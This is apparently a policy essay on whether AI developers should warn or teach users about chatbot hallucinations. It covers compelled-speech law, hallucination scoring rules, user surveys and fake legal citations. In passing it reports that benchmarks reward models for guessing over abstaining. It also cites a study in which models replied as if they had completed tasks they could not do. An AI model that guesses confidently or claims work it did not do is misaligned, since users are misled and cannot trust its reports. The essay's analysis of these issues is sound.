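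NetChoice raised a further objection to holding developers liable when it opposed the RAISE Act, another New York AI bill. In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025) argued that the act would wrongly hold developers liable when malicious actors were to blame. This objection doesn't apply to hallucinations, since Meta's chatbot invented the harassment cases without anyone having to trick it.

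CCIA called the bill too vague and Hochul called it too rigid, and legislators will have trouble satisfying both. Fixing the words in advance makes compliance easy but puts "may be inaccurate" on images that make no factual claims, such as a cartoon dragon. If the law instead asks for warnings that suit the context, somebody has to judge afterwards whether a particular warning was suitable. An exemption for art would work for a film studio's image generator but less well for ChatGPT, where people request birthday poems and ask about return periods in the same box. Still, an irrelevant line under a poem does little harm, and a targeted warning would avoid the problem because it would appear only with factual claims that are likely to be wrong. Hochul's complaint therefore supports more specific warnings at least as well as it supports having no law.

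The American Fintech Council comes close to making that argument. In its letter, the council says that a warning on every output gives little guidance on "when caution is warranted, what limitations are material", or how to evaluate an answer. That criticism would also support a duty to teach, but the council wants a narrower law that exempts internal tools, productivity software and ordinary customer service that other rules already cover. The headphone shop's assistant might well be exempt, even though customers may be less likely to doubt it than to doubt ChatGPT.

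The council also fears that customers who heed the notice will distrust accurate information, such as their payment details. This is a reasonable worry about reliable tools. Suppose a bank's assistant reads balances from the bank's own records and gets one in 1,000 wrong. If verifying a balance takes $15 worth of the customer's time, it is worthwhile only when an error would cost more than $15,000. A notice that prompted everyone to phone the bank would waste a lot of time. But the letter gives no error rates for its members' tools, and tested accuracy would be a better basis for an exemption than a company's industry.

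### When a state can make a company speak

Hochul's constitutional doubt concerns the First Amendment, which protects companies in the United States from governments that force them to speak as well as from governments that silence them. How easily a law survives depends on the kind of speech it compels:

1. A law that makes someone deliver a particular message normally faces strict scrutiny. The state has to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Few laws pass.
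2. Courts are more lenient about commercial speech, which at its core does no more than propose a transaction. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
3. The most lenient test applies when a business has to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its own goods or services. The requirement has to be reasonably related to an interest such as preventing deception, and it can't be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

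The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, and the Supreme Court let the state require such ads to say that those clients might still owe court costs.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Supreme Court limited the *Zauderer* test. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to tell clients about free or low-cost services from the state, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* didn't apply, because the notice wasn't about the centres' own services and abortion is a controversial topic. It also found a separate notice for unlicensed centres unduly burdensome, partly because a long text in several languages could drown out a centre's own message. But the Court said it wasn't questioning long-accepted health and safety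 warnings or factual disclosures about commercial products.

Two federal judges have since reached opposite results on notices that online businesses must show. In October 2025 Judge Jed Rakoff upheld New York's law on personalised prices, which requires sellers to state "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, reproduces much of the ruling in *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"* (2025). Retailers had argued that the sentence makes algorithms sound dangerous. Rakoff answered that it was literally true, that the retailers were only speculating about how customers would react, and that a statement doesn't become controversial because a company would prefer not to make it. The retailers have appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *National Retail Federation v. James* (2026) that Rakoff applied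 the wrong test and that New York never showed any public harm. The privacy group EPIC (2026) has filed a brief supporting the law.

In November 2025 Judge William Martínez blocked a Colorado law that required social media companies to inform minors about the effects of social media on their brains and health. Companies could write the message themselves. One way to comply was to show a pop-up when a minor had spent an hour on the platform in a day or was using it late at night, and repeat it at least every 30 minutes. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) treats the messages as expressive speech because they weren't advertisements, they concerned social media in general rather than a particular product, and the companies had no economic reason to deliver them. The law therefore faced strict scrutiny and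 probably failed, because Colorado could have encouraged voluntary notices or informed minors itself.

Colorado has appealed too. Eighteen attorneys general support it and call the messages "fact-based notices", according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* (2026). The Center for Democracy & Technology and other groups told the appeals court that the message is "neither factual nor uncontroversial", according to MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (2026). *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked* (Hoggard, 2026) reports that a similar law in Minnesota has been on hold since July 2026, and *'No 1st Amend exception for CA'* (Bilyk, 2026) describes a challenge to California's. New York's social media labels became law even though NetChoice had asked Hochul for a veto. Those labels look more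 vulnerable to a legal challenge than the AI notice she rejected, since researchers still disagree about what social media does to teenagers, while nobody argues that chatbots are always right.

### Does a label need incontrovertible science?

CCIA told Hochul that courts have allowed mandatory warning labels "only in cases when the science is absolute and incontrovertible", as with cigarettes, and that this was not such a case. Its source is a blog post about social media labels by Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

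This is wrong as a description of the law. New York's price label doesn't rest on any science. In a case Rakoff cites, a federal appeals court also applied the *Zauderer* test to calorie counts on restaurant menus, although the restaurants objected to singling out calories over other nutritional facts. Settled science doesn't guarantee that a label will survive, either. The dangers of smoking were beyond serious doubt in 2012, but a federal court still rejected graphic images for cigarette packets because the government meant them to provoke emotion rather than convey facts.

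CCIA's claim resembles a narrower rule. The Colorado order quotes a definition under which a statement is uncontroversial if there is no good-faith scientific or evidentiary dispute about its truth and it isn't integral to a live political or moral debate. That definition is a serious obstacle for a label about teenagers' mental health. But the rule applies to what the label says, and "outputs may be inaccurate" would pass even CCIA's stricter version. OpenAI displays almost the same sentence to its users, and CCIA doesn't explain what part of it is in dispute.

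### The notice and the lesson in court

The AI notice would therefore likely satisfy most of the *Zauderer* test. It is factual, concerns the company's own product, and imposes little burden because it is one line of text. It also counteracts the false impression of accuracy that chatbots create by stating wrong answers as fluently as right ones.

It is less certain that the notice counts as commercial speech. An accuracy notice appears next to an answer, often in a free product, rather than next to a price like the label Rakoff upheld. Martínez regarded social media feeds as expression, and an AI company could argue that its chatbot's answers are too. But an appeals court had earlier treated health warnings on pornographic websites as commercial speech because the sites' main purpose was to sell something. The AI notice describes one product and doesn't make the company take a position on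 a social question, so it is probably closer to the price label than to Colorado's pop-ups.

Hochul's point about art is stronger. On a tool for making films, the warning "may be inaccurate" doesn't refer to anything in particular, and the state would be attaching its own words to someone's creative work. But to have the whole law struck down before it took effect, challengers would have to show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its constitutional ones. That would be difficult because so much of what the law covers is chatbots answering factual questions. A bill limited to those chatbots would probably survive.

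A compulsory lesson would be harder to defend, starting with its content. "This model sometimes invents references" is a factual statement that a tester can confirm. But GPT-6 Astra's published hallucination rate was about twelve times as high on one test as on another. If the state told OpenAI which figure to teach, it would take sides between testers. If it left the choice to OpenAI, it would make the company publish its own assessment of its model's weaknesses, and courts have been wary of such requirements. Martínez relied on a case in which an appeals court blocked California from making businesses report on the risks their services posed to children, because the reports would contain "highly subjective opinions". Error rates are easier to measure than harm to children, so a lesson that reported results from a named test would be easier to defend than one about using AI wisely.

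A mandatory lesson is also more burdensome than a notice. A line under the text box doesn't delay anyone, but users would have to finish the lesson before asking their first question. Under *NIFLA*, a court could find this unduly burdensome even if every sentence in the lesson were true. An explanation that users can skip would be easier to justify.

If a court applied strict scrutiny, it would almost certainly strike down the required lesson, because the state could teach people itself. Colorado argued that school classes can't replace a message at the moment of use. Martínez replied that even if the companies' messages worked better, the difference wasn't large enough to justify forcing them to speak. New York could likewise test chatbots, publish where each one fails and pay for public classes. The state would struggle to keep up with new models, but a judge who followed Martínez probably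 wouldn't accept that as a reason to make OpenAI teach users.

A legislature that wants more than a general notice would therefore do best to require a short disclosure similar to a calorie count, such as how often a model answered legal or medical questions wrongly on a specified test. The First Amendment limits only what governments can demand, so OpenAI is free to put a full lesson in ChatGPT. These constitutional doubts weaken the case for a statute, but not the argument that developers morally owe users an explanation.

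## The case for fixing the product instead of teaching the user

Notices and lessons don't remove the model's errors, so the user still has to find them. Critics who would rather fix the product think this burden belongs with the developer, who can measure the errors and correct many of them once for everybody. Each user, by contrast, has to learn the lesson separately and remember it at the right moment. If ChatGPT invents return periods for headphones, a change to the model or its search tool can protect even buyers who missed the lesson or didn't check the shop's policy.

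These critics also suspect that developers warn users about flaws instead of fixing them. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) reported that AI companies could do more to limit hallucinations but were putting speed and scale first, while reminding users that they couldn't trust every fact.

### Design, guard, warn

Safety engineers first try to design a hazard out of the product. If they can't, they put a guard between the hazard and the person, and they use warnings only for whatever danger is left. ISO 12100, the international standard for machine safety, sets out this order. The maker of a paper shredder would look for a mechanism that can't cut fingers, then make the slot too narrow for a finger, and only then print a warning on the lid.

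Warnings come last because they work only if people notice, understand, remember and act on them. If 80% of people get through each of the four stages, the warning protects only 41%. A narrow slot protects nearly everyone, including a child who can't read.

For a chatbot, designing out the hazard means training the model to answer correctly or admit that it doesn't know. A guard could be software that compares the answer about headphones with the shop's own page and withholds it if they differ. Notices and lessons are warnings. (Courts in product cases often prefer a safer design to a warning too.)

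The comparison with machines only partly supports the critics. A shredder with a narrow slot still shreds paper, but a chatbot that declines every doubtful question is less useful. ISO 12100 also requires makers to warn users about the risks that remain. The engineer's rule of fixing hazards before warning about them is therefore an argument against teaching people to live with errors the developer could reasonably have removed, but not against teaching them about the rest.

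### Careless speech

Wachter and colleagues want the law to require developers to fix "careless speech". They use the term for answers to factual questions that an average user would reasonably take to be true, but that have at least one of several defects. An answer may contain wrong or invented facts, leave out vital context, present one school of thought as the whole debate, misreport its sources, cite none, or give no sign of uncertainty. Telling a customer that they have 14 days to return headphones could therefore be careless speech even though it is correct, if the shop doesn't take back opened ones.

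Wachter and colleagues worry less about spectacular fabrications than about subtle errors that only an expert would notice. A single error misinforms one person, but as people repeat such errors and developers train new models on the results, shared knowledge gets worse. Teaching is a poor remedy because a lesson can't give users the expertise to see subtle mistakes, and users have too little personal reason to check. The earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile includes only the user's own loss, so someone who follows it perfectly will still pass on errors whose harm to others outweighs the effort of checking.

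Wachter and colleagues propose a legal duty for developers to minimise careless speech. Developers would have to align their models with the facts, draw on a range of sources, report publicly on how they do it and involve the public on contentious topics. They don't want any company or government to be the sole judge of truth, so the duty they propose concerns how claims are investigated and justified.

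Wachter and colleagues found no general duty of this kind in EU law. They consider the most promising precedent to be a German case about Google's autocomplete, which suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" to people who typed in a businessman's name. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice held that this infringed the man's rights. The court reasoned that users expect the suggestions to have some real connection with the person, even though the software drew on other people's searches. Google didn't have to filter suggestions in advance, but once someone told it of an infringement, it had to prevent similar ones. Wachter and colleagues read the case as implying that even people who know how the software works still expect it to be accurate. If so, explaining how a chatbot works won't be enough to stop people believing it. But the case was about a man's reputation, so it may not apply to errors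 that defame nobody, such as a wrong return period.

Nobody can say in advance how few errors would satisfy a duty to "minimise" them, a weakness that opponents of compulsory teaching would recognise. But a model's answers are at least easier to test than a user's understanding. The duty also overlaps with teaching. Since a missing sign of uncertainty counts as a defect, a developer would have to make its model show users when an answer is doubtful, which is a targeted warning.

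### Does mandated disclosure work?

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made a much broader case against mandatory disclosure as a form of regulation. They considered loans, medical consent, privacy policies and many other areas, and concluded that disclosure rarely achieves its purpose. For it to work, lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must explain it well, and people must read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. Many people don't want to make decisions that way. Lawmakers keep requiring disclosure anyway because it looks cheap and provokes little opposition, and it can displace more effective rules.

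Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that disclosures add up. Each may be reasonable by itself, but it competes with all the others for the same person's attention. A one-minute lesson about ChatGPT is short, but the user's bank, pharmacy and phone maker may each want a minute too, and OpenAI may want another when it changes the model.

Defenders reply that disclosure works when it is simple and reaches people where they already make the decision. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argue this in *Full Disclosure* (2007), and one of their best examples is the hygiene grades that Los Angeles restaurants have had to post since 1998. An early study credited the grades with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness. But Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader found in 2019 that nearby counties without new grades had a similar fall, because a large salmonella outbreak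 had raised earlier admissions across the region.

A stronger defence of disclosure is that it can improve a product even if few customers read it. Food companies in the United States removed trans fats from many products around 2006, when labels had to start listing them. Published error rates for legal or medical questions might put similar pressure on AI developers. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's critique is therefore a strong objection to long lessons and courses, but a much weaker one to a note beside a doubtful answer or a public score that developers compete to improve.

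### Why models guess

Fixing the product can replace teaching users only if developers get models to stop guessing. Adam Kalai and three co-authors explained why this is difficult in the 2025 paper behind OpenAI's account of hallucinations. Part of the problem arises in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. The model can learn spelling from patterns in that text, but no pattern reveals a person's birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. The team asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

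Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but the tests that developers use to compare models discourage it. These tests usually give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing always has the higher expected score. The team examined ten influential benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing hallucinations. Developers choose their data and methods partly by such scores, so training favours models that guess when they don't know the answer.

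### A penalty for wrong answers

The paper's remedy is to change the grading and tell the model about it in the question. A correct answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer now costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is the confidence the examiner wants the model to have before it answers. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can then expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

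points from answering. This is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$, so a model does best by answering when it is more than $t$ sure and abstaining otherwise. For a model that is 60% sure:

| Required confidence $t$ | Cost of an error | Expected score for answering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Abstain |
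| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which is a slip.)

Penalising errors is an old idea that some school exams have used. Kalai's team wants to build it into the benchmarks developers already care about, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence beside nine others that reward guessing.

### What it costs in answered questions

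A more cautious model also withholds some correct answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, measured this with four models that were at or near the frontier a year ago. They put the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA to each model twice, and had the model judge whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, it abstained. The published scores imply these changes, to within about a percentage point:

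| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

GPT-5 gave 7 fewer correct answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Most users would probably accept that trade, but on an accuracy leaderboard its score would have dropped from 49 to 42. If the leaderboard subtracted a point for each wrong answer, the score would have risen from 5 to 28.

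Researchers have also trained models directly to be more cautious. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a model learned to abstain on 55.2% of the short factual questions in PopQA and 27.5% of the hard science questions in GPQA. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms, because it mostly abstained on questions it would have gotten wrong. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers can control the trade-off by adjusting the reward for "I don't know".

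But the scoring rule can work less well in training than in exams. According to *KARL* (2026), a model trained with a fixed score of 1 for right answers, 0 for abstaining and −1 for wrong ones can fall into an "abstention trap". Early in training it gets most hard questions wrong, so it learns to decline them before it learns to answer them, and its accuracy stops improving.

### Have developers adopted it?

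Developers have adopted parts of the idea, at least in how they measure their models. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, as Kalai and colleagues note, but give no numerical values. Anthropic reports a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and Artificial Analysis does much the same in its public index. Under both scores, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, a threshold that may be fine for trivia but is far too low for questions about medicine doses.

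Reporting a score doesn't oblige a company to improve it. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

It is harder to find out whether companies penalise wrong answers in training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) notes that the reward functions behind frontier reasoning models "are not documented". GPT-6 Astra has a much lower hallucination rate than its predecessor. This is consistent with OpenAI having started to reward abstention, but other changes in training could have lowered the rate.

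### What a better model leaves to the user

Some errors would remain even if a developer did all this. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can be correct on every possible input. It concludes that, if the proof is correct, the practical aim is "management and disclosure, not elimination". OpenAI accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions are unanswerable, but says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. The proof matters little for the duty to teach, because it doesn't show how often a model will fail on questions people actually ask.

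But OpenAI's reply has a practical gap, because a model can abstain only when it has some sign that it might be wrong. If it gives the same false return period twice, the consistency check won't catch the error. The check misses the errors the model repeats most reliably, so a user who asks again to make sure will get false reassurance. Other errors come from what the user left out. If the woman doesn't mention that she bought the headphones from another seller on the shop's website, a model could be justifiably confident about the wrong policy.

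Somebody also has to choose $t$, and the right value depends on what the user will do with the answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. A model can sometimes infer the stakes from the question, but the obituary writer and the person preparing a pub quiz may ask for an actor's date of birth in the same words. Users could set $t$ themselves, for example by asking for an answer only if the model is at least 90% sure. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely do this, and few would think of it unless somebody told them.

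The models they tested also didn't respond well enough to such instructions. When told that "I don't know" would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a correct answer, which sets the same thresholds as penalties of 3 and 9, all four abstained more often. But they still got so many questions wrong that they would have earned more by declining every one. An instruction to guess had a stronger effect. GPT-5-mini normally got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong. When told that only correct answers counted, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, or almost ten extra errors for each extra correct answer. Users ought to know this before they ask a model for its best guess.

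Rarer errors may also make users less watchful. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Even so, the total number of misses fell from about 3.5 per 100 pictures to 0.3. Improving a model lets more errors get past users only if their vigilance falls faster than the error rate. Suppose 21% of citations are wrong and a user catches half of the errors, so she misses 10.5 bad citations per 100. If the error rate falls to 12% and she stops checking, she misses 12, but if it falls to 2%, she misses only 2 even without checking.

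Better models weaken the duty to teach by making each lesson worth less. If a check costs $15 and always works, a user of a model with a 21% error rate should check whenever a mistake would cost more than about $71. At a 2% error rate, that threshold rises to $750, so fewer people would have any use for the lesson.

However, the users who still need the lesson are less likely to work it out for themselves. A user who checks ten answers from a model that is wrong one time in five has an 89% chance of finding at least one error. If the model is wrong one time in 100, the chance is about 10%, and the user may well conclude that it is always right. A lesson about such a model would focus less on which kinds of question it gets wrong and more on checking answers when a mistake would be serious and not pushing the model to guess after it has declined. Developers could build some of this into the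 product. If a chatbot asked "Is this for something important?" before giving a doubtful date, the obituary writer could say yes without having been taught anything about the model.

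## Whether users already know

Teaching users about a model's limitations is only worthwhile if it tells them something they don't know. Opponents of a duty to teach say most people already know that models make mistakes, and surveys suggest this is true. There is much less evidence that people know how often models make mistakes, or on which questions.

### That chatbots make mistakes

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, 96% said they knew at least a little about AI, and about half used chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Neither figure measures awareness of errors, but Pew also asked non-users about five possible reasons for not using chatbots, and a majority said potential inaccuracy was one.

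Survey results depend partly on how the answer options are worded. The security company F-Secure surveyed 1,500 consumers in the US and UK in April 2026 for *AI chatbots* (2026). Only 23.6% of the 280 who didn't use chatbots picked "wrong information" as a reason from a longer list. Another 42.9% picked "don't trust them", which may partly be the same worry.

F-Secure found that 89.5% of chatbot users considered it their own responsibility to check the answers, so they probably also believed that the answers might be wrong. About 42% of users had felt uncertain because they couldn't tell whether a response was accurate. The exact size of the first group is doubtful, because F-Secure describes the 89.5% both as taking "full or partial" responsibility and as taking it "fully or mostly". F-Secure also sells protection against online risks.

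### How often they make them

Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports an August 2025 survey of 5,153 US adults, a quarter of whom got news from chatbots, even if only rarely. Of that quarter, 16% said they often or extremely often came across news they thought was inaccurate, 22% said rarely or never, and 29% weren't sure. About a third found it difficult to tell what was true, and 42% couldn't say whether it was difficult or easy.

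These are impressions, and Pew didn't compare them with the chatbots' actual answers. People who don't notice errors won't report them. Among people under 30 who got news from chatbots, 59% said they saw inaccurate news at least sometimes, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. Younger people may get worse answers, or they may be better at spotting errors. Experiments comparing users' confidence with a model's accuracy have found gaps between the two.

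Experience could teach people how often a model is wrong, but only if they check its answers. Three surveys asked about this:

- University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) covers employees who use AI at work. They were part of a sample of over 48,000 people in 47 countries, surveyed between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025).
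- F-Secure asked chatbot users how often they check answers.
- Clear Spark Digital's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (2026) is a press release about a survey of 2,127 US adults, and the weakest source of the three.

| Survey | Checking that users reported |
|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | About half critically evaluate AI output most of the time or always |
| F-Secure | 29.9% check regularly, 34.6% only sometimes, 35.5% rarely or never |
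| Clear Spark Digital | 17.4% always verify |

The results differ partly because "always" is a much stricter standard than "regularly". Headline figures can also exaggerate how often people skip checking. The University of Melbourne and KPMG report that 66% of employees had relied on AI output without evaluating it, but this combines 24% who had done so "rarely" with 42% who had done so at least sometimes.

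A low rate of checking doesn't prove ignorance either. In the earlier example of 100 questions at work, the user who did best checked only 20 answers, and would have told F-Secure that they check "only sometimes". It matters more whether people check the answers that need checking. F-Secure says people don't check more when the subject is more sensitive, but its published figures can't show this because they compare kinds of user rather than kinds of question.

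In F-Secure's survey, 47.3% said they don't question a response further if it sounds right. That is a poor test, because wrong answers can sound right too. Of those who do check, one in five ask the same chatbot again, which can give false reassurance.

People may also describe themselves too favourably in self-reports. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) instead examined behaviour in 9,830 Claude conversations from one week in January 2026. When Claude produced something like a document or an app, the share of conversations in which users checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower than in other conversations. Anthropic suggests that polished work may look as if it needs no checking. But it couldn't see checks that people made outside the chat, such as running an app to see whether it works.

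### On which questions

People have theories about where chatbots fail. In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), participants said that ChatGPT's errors often involved highly specific or technical topics, which fits what is known about chatbots' unreliability on obscure facts. Most thought they could generally tell when it was wrong, especially on subjects they knew well. One participant relied partly on whether an answer was phrased in a "weird way". Confidence on familiar subjects is reasonable, but people often turn to a chatbot because they don't know the subject.

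How often a model signals doubt when it is wrong depends on which company made it. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's models got one of the test's simple questions wrong, they expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of cases, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. A user who has learned from Claude to treat hesitation as a sign of error would get no such warning from most of ChatGPT's wrong answers. About three-quarters of wrong answers came from misreading images, a weakness few people would guess from how well these models write.

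Using a chatbot doesn't reliably correct such misunderstandings. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined real conversations in which people asked for things the model couldn't do. Sometimes the model refused. At other times it responded as if it had done the task, or attempted it without mentioning the problem, so the user had no way of learning where the limit was. It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what a user believed, though, and some of these people may have suspected the model would fail and asked anyway.

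A rule can be correct but too crude to show how much the risk varies. "Check the references" is good advice for someone reading about rosacea, where ChatGPT-5.2 invented at least 18% of them. But *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) cites a test in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of references on scientific topics with a broad consensus. The tests used different methods, so topic may not explain the whole difference, but a user who had seen only one result would badly misjudge the other.

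Researchers have mostly not tested whether people are more careful with riskier kinds of questions. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people deal with AI errors and found none that varied the kind of content to see whether users' scrutiny changed. The studies measured whether people relied on an answer more often than whether they doubted or checked it. It is plausible that users don't know which questions to worry about, but the evidence comes more from interviews and transcripts than from experiments.

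### Who is keenest to use AI

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* that people who know less about AI tend to be more open to using it. In one of their seven studies, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI and then rated how much of four writing assignments they would give to a chatbot. Ratings were about half a point lower on the five-point scale for every ten additional correct answers. In another study, of 401 online participants, those with lower scores reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months.

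In a study of 1,000 people, those who scored lower on AI literacy rated AI as less capable and feared it more, yet were more interested in using it. Tully and colleagues explain this interest by saying that AI seems magical to people who don't understand how it can do things that appear to need human feelings or a personality, such as writing a love poem. If so, telling these people that chatbots make mistakes may not put them off, because they already don't think especially highly of chatbots.

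This is limited evidence about hallucinations, because Tully and colleagues measured general knowledge of AI and willingness to use it, not whether people knew about errors or checked for them. The pattern also reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human traits, where people who knew more about AI were more willing to use it. Looking up a return period is probably such a task.

Tully and colleagues suggest that companies may benefit from marketing AI to people who know less about it, and warn that demystifying AI could make it less appealing. A developer that took this advice would have a commercial reason not to teach users about its models' limitations.

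### When the model knows and the user still gets it wrong

In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios. Some participants had a chatbot to help them identify the possible condition and decide what to do. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. Blanchard and colleagues note that these participants did no better than people who relied on whatever they would normally use.

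Ignorance of hallucinations can't explain most of this gap of 60 percentage points, because the models were usually able to give the right answer. Much of the loss happened in the conversation, where people left out important symptoms and didn't always pick the right condition when a model mentioned it among several. Someone who knew all about hallucinations could easily have made the same mistakes. Extra suspicion might have made things worse by leading people to reject correct suggestions.

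The participants weren't ill, and the models, which included GPT-4o, are now old. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But the study also shows a problem with teaching people how often a model is wrong. A patient who read that a chatbot identifies the condition 95% of the time would expect far too much, because testers get that result by typing in a complete description of the case, which patients don't do.

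### Lawyers who should have checked

Lawyers have a professional duty to check what they file, and invented citations are probably the best-known weakness of chatbots. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of legal decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, usually fake citations. It had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

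One of the earliest entries is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which a lawyer trusted ChatGPT. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) reports that the brief cited at least six decisions that didn't exist and that the lawyers at first stood by them when the court asked. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. The lawyer who had used ChatGPT said he hadn't known it could make up cases, which was believable at the time. Willison expected the publicity to "inoculate" other lawyers, but later called that assumption naive (Willison, 2025). In October 2026, the legal data company Vaquill counted 4 US entries involving lawyers from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 so far.

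By 2026 a lawyer had little excuse for not knowing that chatbots invent citations, and looking up a citation takes only minutes. So at least some of these people probably knew that the model could err and which part of its answer to check, but didn't check it.

The database can't show how common this is, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, how many catch the errors in time, or how many fake citations courts miss. The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers, and 587 entries involve them. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Most of the US entries, 885 of the 1,492 that Vaquill counted, involved people representing themselves, who may never have heard of *Mata* and may not know how to look up a case. Fake citations are also unusually easy for a court to detect. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal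 Work Against Real Court Records* that AI can produce arguments that subtly harm the client, and those are less likely to end up in the database.

The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. The fall may shrink as Charlotin finds more decisions. The database grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, more than the fourth quarter's total, so some additions were probably older cases. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the decline. If that's right, developers' product improvements have done more to keep fake cases out of court than three years of embarrassing headlines.

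### What is left to teach

Those who think a plain notice is enough are right that most users already know chatbots make mistakes, so the notice can only serve as a reminder. Widespread awareness may help companies in court, since sellers generally don't have to warn of obvious dangers. But the specific patterns in those mistakes aren't obvious, such as that chatbots get the birthdays of minor actors wrong more often than those of famous actors.

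Advocates of a duty to teach should therefore want lessons on where chatbots fail and how to check their answers, not on the fact that they can be wrong. Bean's study suggests also teaching users how to ask, since a patient who lists every symptom may gain more than one who has only learned to be suspicious. The lawyers are a harder problem for this position. If people who know that citations need checking still don't check them, a lesson at sign-up may do little, and a warning beside the citation has a better chance of working.

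Even users who know a model can be wrong may have no way to check its answers. The most common reason F-Secure's respondents gave for not checking, at 37.5%, was that they had no reliable source to check against. Teaching users about limitations can't do much about that, but a developer can link each claim to a source, have the model ask about missing symptoms, or run citations through a legal database before the user sees them. Amel Bourdoucen, who wrote F-Secure's analysis, would require chatbots to show when they are uncertain rather than ask people to be more careful.

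## Whether warnings and disclaimers change what users do

Like the warning on a paper shredder, a general disclaimer works only if people notice it, understand it, believe it applies to their case and act on it. Believing it applies is harder with a chatbot because the same line appears under every answer. Even if the woman with the headphones reads it, she has little reason to connect it with the 30 days. People who have seen it hundreds of times may no longer notice it.

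Most experiments make the warning easy to notice. They put it in plain view, show it a few times at most, and use participants who know they are in a study. The results are therefore better evidence of whether people act on a warning they have just read than of whether a small disclaimer still affects their behavior after months of use.

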